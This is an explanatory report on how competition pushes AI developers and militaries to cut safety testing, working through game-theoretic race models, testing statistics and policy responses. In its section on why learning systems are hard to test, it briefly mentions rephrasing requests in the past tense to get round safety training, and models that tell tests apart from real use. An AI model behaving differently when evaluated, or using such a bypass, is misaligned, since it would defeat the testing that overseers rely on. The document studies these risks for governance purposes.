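# Safety testing against speed in the race to field advanced AI

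## The choice between testing longer and fielding first

Anyone who builds a powerful AI system has to decide when to stop testing it and field it, which means putting it into use where customers or troops rely on it. More testing finds more faults, but it also takes weeks or months, during which a rival may field a system first. The first to field often gains profit, a lead in the market or, for an army, an advantage in war. A builder can field sooner by taking a testing shortcut, such as leaving out, shortening or postponing a planned test. Whether the shortcut is a sensible gamble depends on how much it improves the odds of being first, how much danger it adds, and who would suffer if the system failed.

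How long testing should last is politically contested. In May 2026 a draft US executive order proposed a 90-day window for the government to review the most capable models before release. Industry objected and the President put off signing, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Under the order he signed on 2 June, developers voluntarily give the government 30 days of access. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of the earlier version to concern about American competitiveness in AI.

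The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had more than 100 independent expert contributors, describes the same pressure on companies, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice when they suspect that other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

### What testing consists of

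The most common test is a capability evaluation. Testers give the system a fixed set of tasks and record what it can do, including harmful things such as helping with a cyberattack. Governments now run some of these tests. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that under these agreements developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past them.

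In red-teaming, a group of people or an automated system looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, changing its approach as it learns what works. This can find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. But a red team that finds no failures has not shown that the risk is low, because teams with little access or time often miss faults.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises usually end when an attack produces harmful text. They therefore do not establish whether a user could act on that text, or how far the same user would have got with an ordinary web search. To find out, testers have to compare people who can use the model with people who cannot. This requires recruiting volunteers and giving them time to attempt a task, which is much slower than running prompts through the model.

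Testing takes time partly because rare faults take many prompts to detect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, a tester needs 299 clean answers in a row to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below five percent. By the same arithmetic, a fault that appears once in 10,000 prompts takes about 30,000. Small tests are nearly useless for rare faults. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, a tester can barely distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand times from one that fails half as often. But a shorter test programme can be as strong as a longer one if its tests are better at separating dangerous models from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed against nine in ten dangerous models but only one in ten acceptable ones. If the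 campaign fails, that result is as strong as evidence from roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer, when testing for a one-in-a-thousand fault.

Armed forces call their checks TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. These cover whether a system works, is safe, and does what it was built for. They include operational testing, in which ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions before full fielding. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts on how to test and evaluate military AI. The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to actual use, trials of the whole system as well as its parts, and a new search for hazards whenever the system moves to a different setting.

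Simulation reduces the amount of field testing needed but cannot replace it. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of testing in the US Defense Department by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that a component that scores well on technical tests may not perform well in operations. Testers still have to take the whole system outdoors with a crew, preferably against an opponent trying to confuse it.

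### Why learning systems are harder to test

When a conventional program fails, an engineer can usually trace the fault to a line of code that a person wrote and fix it. Most current AI systems are instead built with deep learning, in which a training process adjusts the strengths of billions of connections until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody wrote the resulting rules, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Testers therefore have to sample the system's behaviour and hope that their tests resemble what users will do.

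Longer testing may not show how a model will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people getting round a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. In another study, models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in the laboratory weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it.

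This difficulty has persisted despite large gains in capability. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) recounts a 2017 assessment by the JASON group, which advises the US Defense Department on science. The group judged deep neural networks immature in reliability and doubted that the usual methods of checking software would work on them. Nine years later, the international report still finds that computer scientists cannot give robust numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet reliability thresholds of that kind.

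Developers can also retrain learning systems on new data after release, without writing new code, and each update casts some doubt on earlier test results. The 2024 white paper therefore treats testing as continuous over a system's life. Because testing has no natural end, somebody has to decide when to stop, and a rival's progress can influence that decision.

### What people mean by a race

In public debate, people use the word "race" for different situations that can occur separately. In an arms race, two or more rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre reports that in 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace put the normal growth of military budgets at 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 percent and sometimes 20 to 25. Scharre concludes that military AI does not qualify as an arms race,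 though he thinks the competition is dangerous for other reasons.

Robert Jervis described the security dilemma in 1978 as a situation in which the steps a state takes for its own security make other states less secure. It can arise without a surge in spending. Making others less secure need not harm the state, since a weaker opponent may be easier to deter, but problems arise when the others respond. Fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons in the First World War, which increased suffering on both sides and gave neither much military advantage.

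In a contest to field first, each side wants its system in use before the other's, and cutting testing is one way to save time. Two companies with no weapons or two armies with flat budgets can be in such a contest. Scharre warns that the mere perception of a race could lead states to cut corners on testing, so a real rival need not be close behind. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models a contest of this kind between two states whose technology endangers both.

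### Hazard, and who bears it

Models of this contest can measure danger over time as a hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of disaster during the year is then 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a disaster in June counts only if none happened from January to May.

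The models differ on who bears the risk of unsafe development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of competing AI developers, the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety procedures. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also makes the risk private. A company that chose unsafe development faces a random draw at the end of the game, and if it loses the draw, it forfeits everything it earned in the race, including the prize. Its rival keeps its own earnings.

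Shared risk works differently, because one builder's disaster ruins the others too. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake, but each one considers only its own stake when it decides how fast to go and ignores the losses it may cause the others. Real shortcuts often carry both kinds of risk. A badly tested armed drone may kill the soldiers who operate it, and it may also fire on the wrong target and widen a war.

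### When a shortcut pays

The basic calculation needs only four quantities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a team a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI first, and 0 if whoever comes first causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity: at e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Write w for the team's chance of being first, s for the probability that its own system causes no disaster, and r for the same probability for the rival's system. The team's expected value is then

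w·s + (1 − w)(1 − e)·r

A shortcut raises w and lowers s. A team gains from it when w·s, the chance of winning safely, rises by more than the value the team loses by making a rival's safe success less likely. That loss is the rise in w multiplied by (1 − e)·r.

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real project. The rival's safety level is 0.80 throughout.

| Choice | Chance of being first (w) | Own safety (s) | Value at e = 1 | Value at e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster |
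|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field early | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.640 | 20% |
| Test first | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.428 | 0.648 | 13% |

Given the same technology, a team that regards losing as a catastrophe should take the shortcut, while a team that regards it as half as bad should test. The choice changes at an enmity of about 0.56.

The last column does not depend on enmity. For people outside the race who care only about avoiding disaster, fielding early raises the risk from about 13 to 20 percent and has no benefit. At high enmity, fielding early is rational for the builder but harmful to everyone else. The gap between the builder's loss and the world's widens further if a disaster would hurt many people whose losses the builder does not count.

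High enmity alone does not justify the shortcut. If the shortcut raised the chance of being first only from 0.45 to 0.50, the value of fielding early at e = 1 would be 0.400, and testing longer would still be better. With these safety levels, the chance has to rise above about 0.53 before any degree of enmity can justify the shortcut. The decisiveness of the race is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, and a builder who overestimates it risks cutting tests for too small a gain in that chance.

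The choice also depends heavily on r, the rival's safety. If r falls to 0.50 and the chances of being first stay the same, the shortcut is the better choice for the builder when enmity is 0.30 or higher. If r drops below 0.35, fielding early is better even at e = 0, because this builder's hurried system is so much safer than the rival's that fielding it early lowers the total chance of disaster. This is the respectable argument for hurrying, and the arithmetic is sound, but the builder has to guess r, and two builders who each think the other is the reckless one will both cut their tests.

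Enmity (e) in this formula is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers e and strengthens the case for testing. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in the race to artificial general intelligence, players who fear second place deploy as if the risk were absent, no matter how large it is. The simple formula allows something similar when r is very low, since waiting gives little protection against a disaster that the rival will probably cause anyway.

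So far the rival has not reacted. In the next example, which also uses invented numbers, two equal builders at e = 1 each choose how much to test. If both test to a safety level of 0.95, each has an even chance of being first and an expected value of 0.475. If only one drops to 0.80 and this raises its chance of winning to 0.65, its expected value rises to 0.520 and the other's falls to about 0.33. The other can then raise its own value to 0.400 by making the same cut, which leaves both at 0.400. Neither gains by going back to full testing alone. A set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own is called a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals might reach one gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others' last cut. Both builders would be better off if both had kept testing fully, but neither can bring that about alone.

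## One-shot models of a race between developers

Economists have modelled races to invent since the 1970s. Loury (1979) related the number of competing firms to how much each invests in research. Harris and Vickers (1987) let firms watch each other's progress, so a leader can discourage those behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that research in these models does not create a risk of a disaster that hits everyone.

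Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added that risk in their 2013 report, which a journal published in 2016. In their one-shot model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it after seeing what the others do. As above, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI first, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, and the probability that this AI causes no disaster is that team's s.

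Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. At µ = 1.5, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth one and a half times the points lost to complete safety. When µ is small, a team can beat a much more capable rival by cutting safety modestly, and when µ is close to 0, no team takes precautions in the only Nash equilibrium.

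A team that makes a very small further cut in safety, ε, might turn a loss into a win. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the change would gain it es. If the team would have won anyway, the cut makes its winning system slightly more dangerous. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal. The result depends on what the teams know about each other, and Armstrong and colleagues solve three cases.

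**No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. The cut changes the winner only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has a probability of ε/µ however many teams there are. The gain is therefore es·ε/µ. The loss is ε/n, because the extra danger matters to the team only when it wins. Setting the two equal gives

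s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability, x, and nobody else's. More capable teams can afford more safety and still come out ahead, so the most capable team always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting safety by ε gives it the score of a slightly more capable team. Since safety rises with capability at some rate s′, one extra point of capability adds only 1 − s′ to the score, and the cut is worth ε/(1 − s′) points of capability. Equating gain and loss leaves es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x. A straight line through zero solves this equation:

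s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. The winner's capability averages nµ/(n + 1), and putting that average into the formula gives the winner's average safety, provided that no team reaches the maximum.

**Public information.** Everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal, which happens at

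s = Δ/e

The leader is as safe as it can be without letting the runner-up overtake it, since taking more risk would gain it nothing. A leader whose lead is at least e can therefore be completely safe. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as the number of teams, n, grows.

With two teams, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, a team without information chooses s = 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent chance of disaster. With private information, the winner's capability averages 1 and its safety is half its capability, so the risk is 50 percent. With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The lead averages 0.5, and the cap on safety raises the risk from 50 percent to 51.9 percent. The same steps give the other rows.

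| Chance of disaster at µ = 1.5 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75.0% |

### Why knowing more raises the risk

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. At e = 1, a team that knows its own capability chooses s = x/n. The strongest team, with x = µ, chooses µ/n, the same level every team chooses under ignorance, and every weaker team chooses less. A weak team has a small chance of winning, and a small cut in safety raises that chance by a large proportion. An ignorant team cannot tell whether it is weak, so it never cuts safety as far as a team that knows it is weak.

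Public information is harmful when the race is close. In the two-team race at e = 1, the leader can be completely safe in only one race in nine. In three races out of four, its lead is too small to allow even the safety level of 0.75 that teams with no information choose.

Lower enmity makes public information less harmful. At e = 0.5, a lead of half a point is enough for complete safety, and with two teams such a lead occurs in four races out of nine. Under private information, a team with the same lead doesn't know it is ahead and has to allow for a rival that is nearly as good. This is why the last two columns change order in the second row. The order changes back when capability matters more. At µ = 3, again with two teams and e = 0.5, the risk is about 8 percent with private information and 16 percent with public information. A private-information race is then dangerous only if every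 team is weak, which is much rarer than a close contest for first place.

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were roughly in the position of teams that do not know their own capability, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That is harder to maintain now that companies sell their systems and can try out each other's. But Fudenberg and Koh note that the systems a company uses internally are often ahead of those it has released, so competitors still cannot see everything. The present situation seems to lie somewhere between the private and public cases. The finding that ignorance is safest also does not hold generally, since *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public information can be safer.

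### When more teams lower the risk

Extra teams never make the race safer when teams have no information or when information is public. With no information, extra teams lower each team's chance of winning, so a team that cuts safety is less likely to bear the extra danger it creates, while the benefit of cutting stays the same. With public information, extra teams shrink the leader's margin.

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33 to 58 percent. At µ = 6, it lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak. Adding the three teams starts to lower the risk at a µ of about 3.8, where the spread in capability is nearly four times the capability a team gives up for complete safety.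 If teams at µ = 6 could see each other's capabilities, the risk would be about 19 percent with five teams and 8 percent with two. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and see a case for dividing them only in very specific situations.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops the assumption that there is one winner and that the losers' systems never matter. In its model, every player fields a product, stronger products win a larger share of the prize, and looser restrictions make a product stronger. If any player's restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe, so the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions.

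In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two players. In his numerical example, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the gain from winning the whole prize. If the race is highly decisive, his formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which every player drops all restrictions, because no player can reduce the danger alone.

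The two models give different results because they treat losers differently. In Armstrong's no-information race, a team that cuts safety is exposed to the added danger only if it wins, and winning becomes less likely as more teams join. In Polborn's model, a player suffers from its own recklessness whether it wins or not, so that harm hardly changes with the number of players. The gain from a small cut in safety falls as players join, because the cut is less likely to be enough to win against more players.

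Polborn's result also requires that ten reckless players are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's calibrated model, the dangers add up, and each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. If extra laboratories leave the industry's total hazard unchanged at a given research share, each bears less of the danger it causes and races harder. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard, laboratories may cut their research shares, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Separate hazards seem the more plausible assumption for AI, since companies train different systems and one may contain a fault that another lacks. Polborn's assumption better suits a danger built into the technology itself, which any developer would trigger at the same point.

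### The cost of safety, enmity and the single choice

In Armstrong's model, each equal increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. In practice the amount varies, because rare faults take far more prompts to rule out than common ones, as Kaur's figures show. Teams in a hurry would probably cut the long searches for rare faults first, so they might give up less safety per week saved than the model implies. Some testing also improves the product, since customers dislike faults too. For both reasons the model overstates the pressure to cut tests, though neither reason applies to faults that are rare, catastrophic and slow to find.

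Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's deployment. A company that expects to copy a leader's successes and avoid its mistakes has less reason to cut its own tests.

Armstrong's model also gives every team the same enmity. Polborn lets players value victory differently and finds that the player who values it most determines the level of restrictions for all. The more cautious players can improve their chances by loosening their restrictions to that player's level without adding to the danger, so they all do. If this is right, average enmity is a poor guide to the risk, and persuading the more cautious players to care less about winning would achieve nothing. In Armstrong's model, by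 contrast, a cautious winner makes the outcome safer because the losers' systems do no harm.

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something that policy can reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model what happens if firms promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise affects the firms' decisions only by lowering enmity. If two firms with public information start at enmity e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profit, enmity falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 51.9 to 29.6 percent. If they value the donations less, treating that money as a loss 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the risk falls only to about 36 percent.

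Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing a safety pledge under a wide range of conditions, most of all when the race is dangerous. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Enforcement is the weak point, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues also keep Armstrong's assumption that a disaster hits all firms equally. A firm that expected to escape the damage would have less reason to take precautions.

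The assumption that each team chooses only once is the hardest to relax within this kind of model. Armstrong and colleagues do not model the gradual trimming of precautions that they think could lead to their equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a static race leaves no room for teams to observe each other and coordinate over time. A team cannot slow down, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it does not, as players can in models that let them wait. One-shot models are therefore best suited to decisions that are hard to reverse or that rivals discover too late to respond, such as quietly dropping a test shortly before release.

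### Splitting a fixed budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the one-shot form but models each firm's budget explicitly. Firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. The more it puts into speed, the better its chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety delays its AGI but lowers the chance that the system causes a disaster.

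In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together move resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. This agrees with Armstrong's no-information case but conflicts with Polborn's earlier paper, although Polborn worked on both papers. Because total resources are held fixed, the comparison describes the break-up of an industry better than the arrival of a newcomer with its own money.

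Their more unusual result is that firms race even when the market is above a critical size, where a firm can expect to lose if somebody reaches AGI. Below that size, it can expect to benefit. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists teach, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

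Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 5 to the winner, a disaster is worth −10 to every firm, and a world without AGI is worth 0. With two equally matched firms and a 10 percent chance of disaster, each can expect 0.9 × ½ × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.25. With five firms and a 20 percent chance, each can expect 0.8 × ⅕ × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. All five would be better off if nobody raced. But if one firm withdraws and this lowers the chance of disaster only to 18 percent, that firm can expect −1.8, which is worse than staying in. Withdrawing would be better for it only if the chance of disaster fell below 12 percent as a result.

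*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a more extreme form of this argument, in which the shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' decisions altogether. In the example above, this would happen if one firm's withdrawal left the chance of disaster unchanged. A company with a large effect on the total risk cannot use this as an excuse to stay in the race, and a company that believes its rivals will cause the disaster anyway may underestimate its own effect.

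Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can spend on both speed and safety, while above it they make the race more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one.

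Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several other policies can help in some circumstances. Mergers reduce the pressure to put resources into speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. A public project that puts safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. These results don't establish how large the effects would be, only their direction. Mergers also have drawbacks outside the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

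A firm could also credibly promise to go slower and spend more on safety. In this model its competitors respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's calculations, however, when one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and risk across the industry falls much less than if the same rule bound everyone. The rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided, and Gan notes that they might not reinforce the restraint at all. On both accounts, a firm has a selfish reason to want common rules. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this explains why AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

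### When developers spend safety gains on speed

Better safety research might avoid these problems by letting developers make systems safer without slowing down. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe examined this possibility in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems that companies deploy are as dangerous as before.

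A safety breakthrough can fail to make AI safer because of risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. In the model, each level of safety allows a certain maximum performance, and a breakthrough raises that maximum. A company could then keep its performance and be safer, or keep its old level of risk and gain performance. If its rivals choose performance, it is under pressure to do the same. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep part of their benefit when people become less careful, but competition between developers can eliminate the whole benefit of a breakthrough.

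Risk compensation stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more performance becomes too expensive to be practical. Companies that care little about safety are already at this boundary. They cannot convert a safety gain into more performance, so the gain makes their systems safer. Companies that are fairly careful are further from the boundary and can use the gain to increase performance. Small improvements in safety research may therefore help most among the least careful developers, while only large improvements are sure to help among the others.

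Armstrong's formula behaves in the same way if a discovery makes every team safer without slowing it down. Two teams with no information, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, have an equilibrium safety of 0.75. If the discovery adds 0.5 to each team's safety, the tradeoff between a little more speed and a little more danger does not change, so both teams reduce their own precautions to 0.25. Total safety stays at 0.75 and the risk stays at 25 percent. With five teams, equilibrium safety is only 0.3. After the same discovery, they drop their own precautions entirely, but total safety cannot fall below 0.5, so the risk falls from 70 to 50 percent.

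In the Trager model, a discovery can also raise risk above its previous level. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the contest would have to take a particular mathematical form. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) likewise warn that when rival states are developing a technology, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the effect of measures to make it safer.

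Developers need computing power for both safety and performance, so its price affects both. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, summarises a model he developed with Trager and Emery-Xu in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, a higher price for computing power makes evenly matched competitors safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise, the higher price reduces safety more than it slows the race.

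The effect of a new testing tool depends largely on whether it shortens the next test. In the two-team example, a tool that gives every developer the same basic checks without delay can leave the risk at 25 percent, because each further test still slows a developer as much as before. If a tool instead halves the delay from every test, skipping a test gains only half as much speed, and equilibrium safety in Armstrong's formula doubles, up to the maximum of 1. The risk then falls from 25 percent to zero with two teams, and from 70 to 40 percent with five.

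## Models in which waiting makes the technology safer

In a one-shot model, a firm cannot make a pause depend on what its rivals do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Several economists have since modelled when firms would hold back without a government forcing them to.

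Waiting helps for different reasons in different models. A firm that stops developing may add no new danger, safety research may catch up in the meantime, or a test or a rival's experience may reveal a fault.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier further risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

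A firm that continues for a moment longer raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them, with a probability set by the hazard. If its rival stands still, the firm gains from continuing as long as the growth rate of profits from its own progress exceeds the hazard, and it prefers to stop once the hazard is higher.

Suppose both firms have reached this point and can observe each other. If one stops, the other stops too, because its rival is no longer advancing. Each firm can predict this, so neither needs a promise from the other. In any equilibrium, the frontier therefore goes no further than this point, but at least as far as the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced from the start.

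Both limits can lie well beyond what would be best for the firms themselves. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 when the firms advance together, and a firm that pulls ahead also takes customers from the other. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and keeps rising. Their formulas then give these results:

| Where the frontier stops | Time | Hazard at that time | Chance of disaster by then |
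|---|---|---|---|
| Best point for the two firms jointly | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower limit in equilibrium | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit in equilibrium | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

In the computed equilibrium with perfect visibility, both firms stop together at the upper limit. The race is therefore not endless, but it can still be very dangerous. Each firm has a reason to continue because it could win customers from the other, although the two firms gain nothing overall when customers move between them.

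A higher hazard makes the firms stop earlier, but only because stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if systems already built stay dangerous, a firm cannot escape the present hazard by stopping. It then weighs only the extra hazard from going further, so a severe but constant hazard does not restrain it. A firm that already faces a high risk also has less future profit to protect. The qualification is serious for AI because a model can fail or be misused for as long as people use it.

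### Slow news and distrust

When one firm stops, its rival may not notice immediately. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If this delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain, though there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. With a shorter delay, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm would rather stop second, so both race somewhat past the upper limit. The average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

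In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the delay has to be very long to do this much damage. A firm's future is worth 10 times its current profit if both firms stop at once, 1.2 times if both race forever, and 0.7 times if it stops and its rival never does. Because a successful stop is worth so much, an endless race can persist only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average, whereas disaster would arrive after an average of one unit of racing.

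Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. In the same example, with news taking two units of time on average, every equilibrium is an endless race when each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are low because the example's hazard is extreme, so even a small chance that both firms stop is valuable.

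Better information can at first make restraint harder. If two firms agree to stop on a certain day without waiting for proof, each is tempted to continue until it sees that the other has stopped. When news is slow, checking is unattractive because the firm has to keep racing for a long time to find out. Faster news shortens that time and makes checking more attractive, but if both firms insist on checking first, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a rational rival will then follow almost at once.

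With an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, the agreed stop can hold if news takes longer than about 2.3 units to arrive. It fails if news takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, and restraint becomes possible again below 0.6. In this example, the range in which the stop fails disappears once the chance that the rival is rational exceeds roughly 12 percent. The result is therefore a reason to avoid partial monitoring between rivals with very little trust in each other, but only a weak argument against transparency between firms that mostly believe each other to be rational.

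### Pausing while safety research catches up

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and resume development whenever they like. The level of capability that is safe to use rises at a steady speed, g, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger until capability passes this threshold. Both firms then face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Racing means developing at full speed, set at 1, and pacing means holding capability growth to g.

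A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If two equal firms both race, their profits grow at α − β, and if both pace, at g(α − β). Write r for the rate at which they discount future profit and λ for a constant hazard above the threshold. Starting on the threshold, the value of each firm in multiples of its current yearly profit is

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

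racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With α − β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15 as yearly rates, pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth 12.5 if the hazard is 3 percent a year and 6.7 if it is 10 percent. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 5 percent a year.

At a 3 percent hazard, both firms are better off racing, and no agreement to pace would hold. Racing for ten years carries a 26 percent chance of disaster, while pacing carries none. The firms accept the risk because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard. In this range of hazards, the firms' interests conflict with the public's, so helping the firms trust each other would achieve nothing.

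The equilibria depend on two cutoffs:

- Below a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain pacing. This is 5 percent here, the same as in the comparison of values.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. This cutoff depends on α itself as well as on the difference α − β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, it is 15 percent.

When the hazard is between 5 and 15 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 10 percent, two firms can be stuck in a race worth 6.7 to each when pacing would be worth 10. If both slowed down, each would give up some growth but lose less to its rival's progress. A firm that slows alone gives up the same growth without that benefit, so slowing alone is worthwhile only at a higher hazard. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so firms are more likely to get stuck when each one's progress hurts the other's profits more.

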